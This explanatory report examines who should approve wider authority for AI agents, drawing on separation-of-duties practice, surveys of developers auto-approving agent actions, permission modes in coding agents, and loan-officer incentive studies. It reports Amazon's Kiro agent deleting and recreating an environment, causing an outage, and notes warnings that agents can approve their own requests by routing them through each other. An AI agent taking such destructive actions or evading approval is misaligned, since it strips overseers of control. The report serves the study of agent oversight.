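# Who should approve more authority for an AI agent: separation of duties and conflicts of interest

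## What it means to give an AI agent more authority

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or devices, as well as producing text. For example, a program that reads a complaint, looks up the order and refunds the customer is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains a shop's returns policy is not. Companies use agents to write software, repair databases and deal with customers, and somebody sets the limits each agent works within.

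People can loosen those limits in many ways, such as giving the agent a new password, raising the amount it may spend, or no longer checking each of its actions. A grant is a decision that widens what an agent may do, or may do unchecked, for more than a single action. The person who makes a grant often has a reason to say yes, because the agent improves that person's results. Accountants have long handled a similar problem through separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry out and conceal an error or abuse.

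For example, a retailer might let an AI agent pay refunds of up to $50 without approval. For larger refunds, the agent prepares the refund and waits for a customer service employee to approve it. The head of customer service now wants to raise the limit to $500.

### Capability, authority and autonomy

Capability is what an agent is able to do. Authority is what its operators permit it to do. Autonomy is how far it may use that authority without a person approving each action. Each can change without the other two changing.

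Capability changes when the retailer replaces the model inside its refund agent with a better one. The agent may become much better at distinguishing photos of broken plates from photos of intact ones, but its limit is still $50.

An agent's authority can change while the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that a firm has tested under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. When a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the firm cuts the size of the positions the agent may take but leaves its model, strategy, tools and credentials unchanged.

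*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) compares two agents. One can only call a calculator, but it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. The other has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user what to do. The first agent is far less capable but more autonomous. A developer could make the second agent much more autonomous by setting it to stop asking, without changing its model or tools. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability tests.

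Shajari's dimensions of authority include permissions, resources, limits, autonomy, delegation and required approvals. One state of authority is contained in another when it is no more permissive in any dimension. This gives only a partial order, meaning that some pairs of states can't be ranked. Suppose the retailer raises the limit to $500 but restricts the agent to customers who opened their accounts more than a year ago. The agent can now refund $300 to an old customer, which the previous rule didn't allow, but it can no longer refund $40 to a new one. This change is still a grant because it lets the agent do something it couldn't do before, and a requester who presents it as a tightening leaves that out.

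*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme for ExxonMobil that rates an agent's abilities separately from its permissions. Every agent gets a capability level, from C1 to C5, for what it can technically do, and an allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, for what the company lets it do.

| Allowed level | Informal name | What people do | What the agent may do |
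|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out the work and call the agent for single steps | Run one bounded task when someone calls it |
| A2 | Instructions on | Give instructions, make the decisions and act on them | Recommend, without acting |
| A3 | Eyes on | Supervise, and approve or reverse actions | Carry out a workflow under supervision |
| A4 | Mind on | Set goals and constraints in advance, handle exceptions | Carry out open-ended work, including irreversible steps, with no approval of each step |
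| A5 | Mind off | Set policies | Make and execute operating decisions within those policies |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which caps the allowed level. For example, a C3 agent can go no higher than A3. They then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the application before deploying it.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below the cap. An agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data scores C4 but works at A3, because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt the systems that use the data. An assistant for oil-field engineers scores C3 but only gives advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. ExxonMobil could also move the data agent between A2 and A3 without reassessing its capability.

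These cases show that a large firm can restrict agents to less than they are able to do. They don't show whether this prevents mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues leave the evaluation of the scheme to future work. The scheme also relies on a company's existing risk process to decide the decisive question of whether the risk is acceptable. It therefore defines what authority a reviewer can grant but doesn't specify who the reviewer should be.

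A spending limit affects an agent's autonomy as well as its authority, so the retailer's proposal is a bigger change than it looks. A $200 refund now sits at about A3 on this scale, because an employee approves it. Under the new limit it would move to roughly A4, because the same model would make the same judgement with no employee looking at it.

### Approving an action and making a grant

Raising the agent's refund limit commits the retailer to every refund the agent decides to pay under the new rule, including ones nobody has foreseen, whereas approving a single $200 refund commits it only to that refund.

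Software can offer these two decisions in the same prompt. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a permission prompt with four answers that appears when the agent wants to run a project's tests with the command "npm test". "Yes" approves that command once, and "No" refuses it. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" also saves a rule that approves later commands beginning the same way, including in future sessions, anywhere in that code repository. "Yes, and switch to auto mode" approves the command and passes most further checking in the session to a second AI model. Both of the longer answers give the agent more authority. A developer can attach a comment to the plain yes or no, but not to an answer that saves a rule, even though that decision is wider.

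A grant can take any of these forms:

- A credential or role, which lets the agent into a system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each permission name the resource, the operation, the bounds on value, the expiry date, any approval still required and whether the agent may pass it on. An ordinary password specifies none of this.
- A new tool. The retailer might let its agent edit orders as well as refund them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a grant should describe the effects the agent may have in a given task, because an interface can change after someone has approved it.
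- A higher spending limit, as in the retailer's case.
- An "always allow" rule. These can reach much further than they appear to. Some programs exist to run other programs, and Anthropic warns that a rule allowing everything after "devbox run", one such program, also allows a command that deletes the working directory.
- The removal of approval prompts. In Claude Code's manual mode the agent asks before most edits and commands, while other modes drop some or nearly all of these questions. According to Anthropic, recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode unless a setting or an administrator rules it out. The autonomy can thus come from a supplier's default, with no decision by the customer at all.
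- The right to delegate to other agents.

Delegation is the hardest of these to limit. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for authorising chains of agents, distinguishes full delegation, where the delegate acts without constraints, from several limited kinds. An organisation can limit delegation by attaching conditions, setting an expiry date, capping the length of the chain or requiring several people to authorise it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that an agent should pass on only the authority needed for the delegated task.

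Even if no helper has more authority than its parent agent, the helpers together can have more. For example, if an agent with a daily budget of $1,000 starts five helpers and gives each a budget of $900, together they can spend $4,500. *Access Control for Agentic AI* therefore calls for a shared reserve that all the helpers draw on, instead of a separate limit for each. An agent can also have more authority than it seems to. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes agents that cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it.

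### The parties to a grant

The requester asks for the grant. This can be a person, such as the head of customer service, or a system, such as a coding agent that displays a prompt for permission. The approver is the person or body whose consent makes the grant take effect. A beneficiary is anyone whose pay, targets, workload or standing improves as a result. The resource owner is responsible for the data, money or system that the agent would reach. The people affected usually hold none of the other roles. They include customers the agent wrongly refuses and employees whose work it takes over.

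At the retailer, the head of customer service is the requester. If the head's targets include how quickly the department closes complaints, the head is also a beneficiary. If the department controls the agent's settings, the head may be the approver too. The finance director is responsible for the money but might not learn of the new limit until refunds rise. A developer working alone with a coding agent can combine even more roles, as beneficiary, approver and owner of the files. This overlap matters little in a private project, but it matters more when the code runs a hospital's booking system.

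Commercial products already combine some of these roles. Microsoft's documentation for Entra Agent ID, a service for managing agents' accounts, requires each agent identity to have a sponsor, usually a business owner, product manager or team lead. The sponsor requests access for the agent and supplies the business justification. The sponsor is also accountable for access reviews, the periodic decisions on whether each existing permission should continue. For agents in general use, sponsors typically come from the team that uses the agent, so the person who requested the access, and whose team benefits from it, later helps to decide whether the agent keeps it. Microsoft gives technical control to a separate role, the owner, who manages the agent's credentials. This owner is different from the resource owner, who is responsible for what the agent can access.

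An AI agent can gain authority without the resource owner having any part in the decision. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on data-sharing networks, points out that in the design of *Overlaying Governance* any person who holds a permission can start a chain of delegation. The data's owner has no separate say. An employee with legitimate access to customer records could pass that access to an agent without the owner of the records having a chance to object.

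### Separation of duties, from a payment to a grant

A payment involves four duties: authorising it, holding the money or the means of sending it, recording the payment in the accounts, and reconciling the record by comparing it with independent evidence such as a bank statement.

*Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for small local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, shows how four employees can divide duties. Robert takes customers' cash to the bank, Angela makes the accounting entries, Michael checks that each day's deposit arrived in full and on time, and Beth signs cheques and authorises transfers. Robert could still steal cash, but he could not alter the books to hide the theft.

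The guide uses refunds as one example of the risk of combining duties. A cashier who can also issue refunds can pocket a customer's payment and enter a refund to explain the missing money. Where an office has too few people to separate the two jobs, the guide suggests compensating controls (substitute safeguards), such as requiring a manager's approval for refunds above a set amount. The retailer's $50 limit is the same control, applied to an agent instead of a cashier.

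Other bodies divide the work a little differently. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets internal-control standards for federal agencies, divides it into authority, custody and accounting. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025) also state that separation cannot absolutely prevent abuse, because two employees can collude. The University of Missouri System tells its staff that no individual should be able to initiate, approve and review the same action. The classical four duties don't include initiating, which matters a good deal when granting authority because it is the requester's role.

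| Duty | For a payment | For a grant | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising | Approve the payment | Consent to the wider authority | Agree to the $500 limit |
| Custody | Hold the money or the means of sending it | Control the setting or credential that puts the grant into force | Change the limit in the agent's software |
| Recording | Enter the payment in the accounts | Log who asked, who agreed, what changed and until when | Write down the new limit and the reason for it |
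| Reconciling | Compare the accounts with the bank statement | Compare the agent's live permissions and its actions with the log | Check that the limit really is $500 and that refunds stay under it |

A single keypress can combine most of the duties in this table. A developer who tells Claude Code not to ask again authorises the rule and puts it into force, and the software writes it to a settings file. That file is both the permission and the record of it, so comparing the two would not reveal any discrepancy.

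Several proposals apply separation of duties to the agents instead of the people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry guidance in which one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it, and repeats a warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through each other. Dividing the work among agents doesn't determine who first grants them the authority to do it. A company could split its refund process among five agents and still let the head of customer service set the limit for all five.

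Shajari treats independent approval as the counterpart of separation of duties for agents, and explains why it may matter more for them than for employees. A clerk with permission to refund $500 may still hesitate over a suspicious claim for $480, out of professional habit or fear of losing the job. Agents do not face penalties or career incentives as people do, and Shajari argues that organisations cannot assume an agent will use its own judgement to hold back as a trusted employee would. The argument rests on how institutions work and not on measurements, but it fits the retailer's case, where the terms of the agent's authority have to include the restraint a human clerk would bring to each refund.

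The analogy with payments is weaker in two ways. A payment happens once, but a grant of authority lets the agent keep acting until someone withdraws it, so one bad approval can lead to hundreds of bad actions. Reconciliation also catches less, because it can find a limit that someone raised without permission, but nothing like a bank statement shows that an approved limit was too high. If the head of customer service asks for a $500 limit and a manager whose bonus depends on the same targets approves it, every log entry will be correct even if the limit is too high.

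## How wider authority is approved today

The head of customer service at the retailer may have to persuade a finance director before the refund limit goes up, but a developer using a coding agent can usually approve more authority alone. The agent asks for permission in the middle of a task, and the developer, who wants the task finished, answers. Most of the evidence on how people widen agents' authority comes from developers in this position, with a few accounts from inside companies.

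### Users who set their own agent's limits

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command. Another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which has much the same effect because interpreters can run other commands.

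Claude Code has a bypass mode that turns off permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in it. Overall, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Both options give the agent more authority, and the user who approves them is also the one whose work goes faster.

People also loosen the limits as they gain experience. The Decoder reports usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when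 something goes wrong. Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting a cautious default to their taste. Heavy users may also differ from people who gave up after a few sessions.

Interrupting an agent can replace approving its actions only if the user is watching and the damage is slow or reversible. Someone who stops an agent halfway through rewriting a file loses very little, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Users also have more to watch as they get better at the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction from a novice at the task led to about five actions by the agent, compared with about twelve for an expert. On average, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to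 do it, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts mostly concern decisions about how to do the work.

### What 203 developers reported

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers about how much freedom they gave their agents. They recruited participants over five weeks in August and September 2026 through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, responses that failed attention checks and responses completed too quickly.

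The developers rated the autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% of them gave a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. Wu and colleagues estimated that 27.6% of the variance in the ratings came from some developers giving more autonomy than others overall, and only 2.1% came from some activities getting more autonomy than others overall. The other 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in which activities each developer trusts an agent with.

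An agent's autonomy depends a good deal on whose agent it is, although most of the variation remains unexplained. This doesn't quite show that developers ignore risk, because the same activity can carry different risks. Testing, for example, includes writing tests for a hobby game and for a hospital's booking system. But another finding makes it harder to believe that developers are more careful when the work is dangerous. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

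Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. These types included reading secret files, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and other outside connections.

Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code and reviewing actions catch different problems. A developer who studies every line of code could still miss an agent reading a file of passwords and sending it somewhere, because this may leave no trace in the code.

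Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more cautious either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. But the association can't show that awareness makes anyone careless, because the researchers surveyed each person only once. Some of these developers may have come to know about an incident through their own careless approval.

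The survey found no sign that developers who give their agents more freedom make up for it with other protections. These developers tended to approve more without close review, and higher autonomy had no significant association with any of the safeguards that Wu and colleagues asked about. About 63% of respondents required approval or warnings before risky actions, and half required additional human review for high-risk changes, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Because so much depends on the individual developer, Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions an agent may take freely, which need approval and who checks the effects.

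All of these figures come from developers' accounts of their own behavior, which may be mistaken or flattering. The sample isn't representative of developers, and 64% of respondents lived in the United States. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about standing "allow" rules, so someone who has switched off the prompts for a type of action might report few careless approvals of it. They also point out that approving a familiar, harmless action without careful review can be reasonable, so the 64% who reported this habit weren't necessarily making mistakes.

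### When companies drop the sign-off

Organisations are also removing approvals, and not only for code. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said their organisations now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change the live systems that customers use with nobody checking its work. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

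The expert Zorz quotes on the results, Raghu Nandakumara, is a vice-president at the security company Illumio. Security vendors sell more when companies worry about what their agents can reach, so the more alarming figures deserve some caution. The survey also provides little information about the approver. The 70% would include a company that dropped a sign-off after a long review by its risk committee as well as one where a single impatient manager changed a setting.

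Nandakumara says permissions are loose because nobody knows in advance what a new agent will need, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Organisations therefore plan to tighten the limits once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". He thinks the business leader who approved an agent's use should answer for the outcome, while the head of security should control what the agent can reach. At the retailer, that would make the head of customer service answerable for bad refunds, but the same person could still set the limit unless the security team had the power to refuse.

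### Amazon's Kiro agent

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, had a problem. Amazon and the *Financial Times* agree that this happened but disagree about what to conclude from it about AI agents.

The *Financial Times* published *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* in February 2026. According to Engadget's summary, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS would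 normally require it. The employees also described a second, similar incident.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 geographic regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions that an engineer takes on to do a job. The spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user configures it otherwise. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment.

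Amazon told the *Financial Times* that both incidents were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two replies are consistent if the second incident happened somewhere customers couldn't see.

The two explanations of the December event are also easier to reconcile than the argument suggests. If an agent works with its operator's permissions, a role that is too broad for the engineer is also too broad for the agent. Amazon is right that the engineer could have done the same damage by hand. But on either account, nobody seems to have asked whether an agent should be able to delete that environment. It got that ability with the role. The case is therefore a good example of authority that nobody consciously granted, not of a self-interested approver.

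Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week and tracked adoption closely. The figure comes from the *Financial Times*, and Amazon's published statement doesn't mention it. If the figure is accurate, the engineers who decided how freely Kiro could work also had a target for using it, which may have given them an incentive to allow it more freedom. None of these accounts shows that the target affected what happened in December.

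Amazon said afterwards that it had added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that the company hadn't explained who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents. The definition of a peer matters because a colleague with the same usage target wouldn't be an independent reviewer.

In March 2026, after a run of outages on Amazon's retail website, there were reports of a stricter rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) drew on a briefing note, seen by the *Financial Times*, that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon disputed this too, saying that only one of the incidents involved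 AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. But according to internal documents that CNBC obtained, the executive in charge of the retail infrastructure had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The peer review for production access is well established because Amazon itself announced it, but the senior sign-off is not.

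### Asking a teammate

Some workplace tools can send a running agent's request for more access to a person. One example is NVIDIA's OpenShell, open-source software that confines an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment with a list of what the agent may reach. Blanco (2026) reports in *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* that the workplace messaging company Slack is among those adopting OpenShell.

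When an agent running in NVIDIA's OpenShell tries to contact a computer that isn't on its approved list, OpenShell blocks the request and displays it in a terminal window for the operator to approve or deny. NVIDIA keeps these approvals separate from ordinary conversation with the agent. In NemoClaw, its setup for running an agent called OpenClaw inside OpenShell, people can talk to the agent through Telegram, Slack or Discord, but network approvals appear in the terminal.

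The operator is in much the same position as the developer with a coding agent. If the operator gave the agent its task, the blocked request is holding up work the operator wants finished. The resource owner doesn't see the request unless the operator is also the resource owner.

OpenShell also has a slower route. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce and audit AI agent permissions* (2026) describes how a team can keep an agent's permissions in a file alongside the team's code. Anyone who wants to change the permissions proposes an edit, which goes through the same review as any other code change. This leaves a record of what changed and lets a colleague object before the agent gets the new access, although a colleague who shares the proposer's deadline also gains from approving the change.

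Approval inside a chat channel can be looser. BeyondTrust's *Entitle for Slack* describes a general tool for granting access, not designed for agents, that lets a company send a request to a Slack channel where any member can approve it. If the retailer used this for the $500 refund limit and sent the request to the customer service channel, the head of the department would be asking for approval from people whose pay and appraisals depend on the head. Most of them would probably also be glad to have fewer refunds to check.

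Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that works in Slack, moves the decision further from its users. Tenable explains that in shared channels, the agent has its own identity and an administrator configures its permissions once. An administrator outside the team has less reason to approve every request. But the agent uses the same permissions for everyone in the channel, so it might fetch a document for someone who could not have opened it directly. The administrator therefore has to consider everyone who can join the channel, as well as the team that made the request.

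### Fatigue, habit and self-interest

People may approve too much because they have stopped reading the prompts, which is a simpler explanation than self-interest and fits much of the evidence. This loss of attention from answering too many prompts is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

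An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time overall. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

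These testers were not working on their own projects, and a more capable agent would not have helped them meet a sales target or win a promotion. They may have wanted to finish sooner, but they had far less to gain than a developer with a deadline. So people can approve dangerous actions at a very high rate even when they have little conflict of interest. Fatigue during the session can't fully explain this either, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start. Perhaps they were used to approving prompts in their ordinary work, or didn't worry about damaging a system that wasn't theirs. Anthropic published the study to support replacing most of these prompts with automated checks, so it had an interest in showing that human approvers do badly.

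A prompt can also be hard to judge even for someone paying attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. A plan explains what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt may show little more than a line of code. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. They suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

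The survey also contains a few hints of pressure and self-interest. One developer complained that an agent was adding more work than it saved and wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who felt pressure to keep up with others were more likely to say this, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and concerned approving code, not permissions.

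Most of this evidence is also about single actions. Fatigue explains why someone clicks "yes" for the eightieth time that day much better than it explains why a manager raises a spending limit after a week to think about it. A manager who makes one such decision a month isn't worn out by prompts, but may study the proposal carefully and still approve too much. To find out how much of that comes from the manager's own stake, researchers would need to put the same request to people who gain from it and people who don't. None of these studies includes that comparison, and it would be hard to make with usage data from coding agents, because the user nearly always wants the work done.

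## Why the person who gains approves too much

A $500 refund limit would help the head of customer service close complaints faster, while the company would bear most of the losses from mistaken refunds. Someone in this position can judge the risk correctly and still approve a limit that the company should refuse.

### The arithmetic of a grant

Suppose a grant brings an organisation a benefit B and, with probability p, also causes a loss L. On average the organisation gains B − pL, so it should approve the grant when

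p < B/L.

The approver's own sums look different. If the approver personally receives a share a of the benefit and bears a share c of the loss, the approver's average gain is aB − cpL. A purely self-interested approver therefore says yes when

p < (a/c)(B/L).

This is the organisation's cut-off multiplied by a/c. When the two shares are equal, the approver wants what the organisation wants, even if both shares are tiny. When a is larger than c, the approver accepts risks that the organisation shouldn't take.

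In the refund case, suppose the higher limit would save the retailer $40,000 a year in staff time. Fraudsters might also learn to fool the agent during the year, which would cost $400,000. The retailer should raise the limit only if the chance of that happening is below 40,000/400,000, or 10%.

The head of customer service gets 10% of the benefit, through a bonus and easier targets, and bears 2% of the loss. The grant is worth $4,000 to the head and a fraud would cost the head $8,000, so the head approves at any risk up to 50%. A security officer at the same company gets 1% of the benefit and bears 5% of the loss, because people blame the security team for fraud and rarely thank it for quick refunds. The grant is worth $400 to the officer and a fraud would cost the officer $20,000, so the officer refuses at any risk above 2%.

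| | Share of benefit | Share of loss | Highest acceptable risk | Average result at 5% risk | Average result at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 100% | 100% | 10% | gains $20,000 | loses $80,000 |
| Head of customer service | 10% | 2% | 50% | gains $3,600 | gains $1,600 |
| Security officer | 1% | 5% | 2% | loses $600 | loses $5,600 |

Handing the decision to the security officer would replace a bias toward approving with a bias toward refusing. The head approves a grant at a 30% risk, which costs the retailer $80,000 on average, while the security officer blocks one at a 5% risk, which would earn the retailer $20,000 on average.

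Only the ratio of the shares matters, so a small personal stake can badly distort a decision if the approver has even less to lose. If the head's share of the loss fell from 2% to 1%, the head's cut-off would reach 100%, so the head would gain on average from approving the grant unless the fraud were certain. This could easily happen, because the savings would show up in this quarter's figures, while the fraud might come to light after the head had moved to another job.

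The retailer could try to fix the ratio by making the head bear 10% of any loss. The head would then lose $40,000 if a fraud occurred, even if granting the authority had been a sensible decision with a 5% risk. Few managers would accept those terms without much higher pay.

Some losses also fall on outsiders. Suppose the retailer sells goods for small merchants and deducts refunds from what it owes them, and the fraud would cost these merchants another $400,000. When everyone's losses are counted, the grant is worthwhile only if the risk is below 40,000/800,000, or 5%. The retailer's own cut-off remains 10%, so even an approver who shared its interests perfectly would approve too much. Outsiders' benefits count too, so if faster refunds were worth $20,000 to honest customers, the 5% cut-off would rise to 7.5%.

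The model leaves out conscience, professional pride and loyalty to the company, which restrain real managers. It predicts that a manager who gains from an approval will approve too much, but not by how much.

### Loan officers who were paid by volume

In lending, researchers can compare approvers who have a personal stake with those who don't, and so measure how much the stake increases approval. The studies of coding agents lack this comparison, but evidence from lending applies to AI agents only by analogy.

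*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies a pilot scheme at one of the largest commercial banks in the United States. The bank had always paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary. In January 2005 it cut the salaries of about half of the officers in its New England division by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollar value of the officer's loans, a quarter on their number and a quarter on how quickly the officer decided. The bank hoped these officers would go out and find new customers.

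The bank chose officers for the pilot by which personnel computer system they were on. An earlier merger had left it with two systems, and it ran the pilot on the one where the new pay was easier to set up. Officers couldn't switch systems. In 2004, before the pilot, the two groups received similar applications and made similar decisions, and Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant difference on any measure they checked. They then compared how each group changed between 2004 and 2005, using more than 30,000 applications handled by more than 130 officers. Random assignment would have been better, but it's hard to see why one personnel system would have had more reckless lenders than the other.

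Officers on the new pay made 31% more loans, and their average loan was 15% larger. Yet they didn't receive significantly more or better applications than before. They approved 59% of applications, versus 44% to 51% in the comparison groups. They also approved more money than the applicant requested in about 17% of their loans, versus 3.5% elsewhere.

More of these loans then went bad. About 4.3% of the comparison group's loans in 2005 fell at least 90 days behind on payments within a year. The new pay raised this rate by 1.2 percentage points, or 28%. The journal version, *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018), puts the increase at 24%.

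The bonuses were modest. According to an earlier draft, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013), an officer who beat the monthly target by 30% earned a bonus of $935, while the average loan was over $250,000. But the officers had even less to lose from a bad loan. The bank imposed no formal penalty when a borrower defaulted, although an officer who made many bad loans might have suffered for it later. In the model's terms, a was small and c was close to zero.

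As a safeguard, the bank had reviewers check loans after approval, and an officer lost the right to a bonus if more than 5% of approvals had unsatisfactory paperwork or analysis. Defaults rose anyway. A likely reason is that the additional loans looked fine on paper, since their credit scores were no worse than those of the comparison group.

In the 2013 draft, Agarwal and Ben-David estimated that the pilot's loans didn't lose money overall, but that those with a high predicted risk of default did, because the bank charged almost the same interest on them as on safe ones. The model predicts this pattern because a biased approver still makes all the good grants, and the harm comes from the extra ones between the organisation's cut-off and the approver's. A department that reports good average results from its agents could still have made several grants it should have refused.

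The officers' behaviour may have other explanations. They may have acted differently because they knew the bank was watching the pilot, though the effect showed no sign of fading over the year. They may also have read the new pay as a hint from management to take more risk, which Agarwal and Ben-David accept could explain some of the weaker loans. A company that sets its engineers a target for using an AI agent may send a similar hint, whether or not anyone's bonus depends on it.

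Agarwal and Ben-David also describe a similar result from an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper. Loan officers in India approved more applications and made worse loans when their pay rewarded volume.

The 28% figure can't serve as an estimate for AI agents, because a manager who decides on an agent's authority is in a different position from a loan officer. The manager makes few such decisions and seldom gets a cash bonus for each one, which should weaken the effect. But the loan officers judged other people's requests, while the head of customer service would be judging their own.

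### What happened to the risk ratings

Each loan officer interviewed the applicant and gave the loan a risk rating from 1 to 10. These ratings resemble the risk assessment that a manager might attach to a request for a more powerful agent.

The two versions of the study differ on how the ratings changed. In the 2013 draft, Agarwal and Ben-David reported that officers on the new pay gave ratings about 30% of a standard deviation more favourable, even as more of their loans defaulted. The increase was concentrated in borderline applications, where the officer's opinion could change the decision. The draft also found that the ratings had more influence on approvals under the new pay. The later paper, as revised in 2017, found no significant change in the ratings of approved loans, and found that officers relied less on their own ratings and more on outside credit scores.

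So we can't safely conclude that the officers inflated their ratings, but both versions report that the ratings stopped being useful. Agarwal and Ben-David found that in the comparison group, a worse rating went with a higher chance of default. Among officers paid by volume, the ratings had no detectable relation to which borrowers defaulted.

People who rely on a beneficiary's assessment can't reliably correct for its bias. If the head of customer service rates the $500 limit "low risk", the finance director can't adjust for the head's enthusiasm by reading "low" as "medium", because the head might have written "low" whether the risk was low or medium. In that case, the rating contains no information about which it is.

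A small committee at each branch of the bank, made up of the branch manager and the loan officer or officers, approved every loan. The branch manager's pay and career depended on how well the loans turned out, not on how many there were. Approvals and defaults still rose. Agarwal and Ben-David don't show why the managers failed to prevent this, but the managers would have depended heavily on the loan officer, who had interviewed the applicant and written the rating.

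The bank's risk-management division did better. It checked the pilot's results every month, and at the start of 2006 told management that defaults were higher than expected and recommended ending the scheme. Management then returned everyone to a fixed salary. The division relied on actual defaults, which didn't depend on the officers' opinions but took a year of bad loans to appear.

Statistical predictions failed too. Agarwal and Ben-David built a model from the 2004 loans to predict which borrowers would default. It worked for the comparison group in 2005 but not for the pilot. It failed mainly on loans that were unusually large, or larger than the applicant had requested, because the 2004 data contained few loans like them. The retailer would face the same difficulty. Its agent may have a very good record on refunds below $50, but few fraudsters bother to forge evidence for a $40 refund,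 and they have much more reason to do so for a $480 one.

### Bias without bad faith

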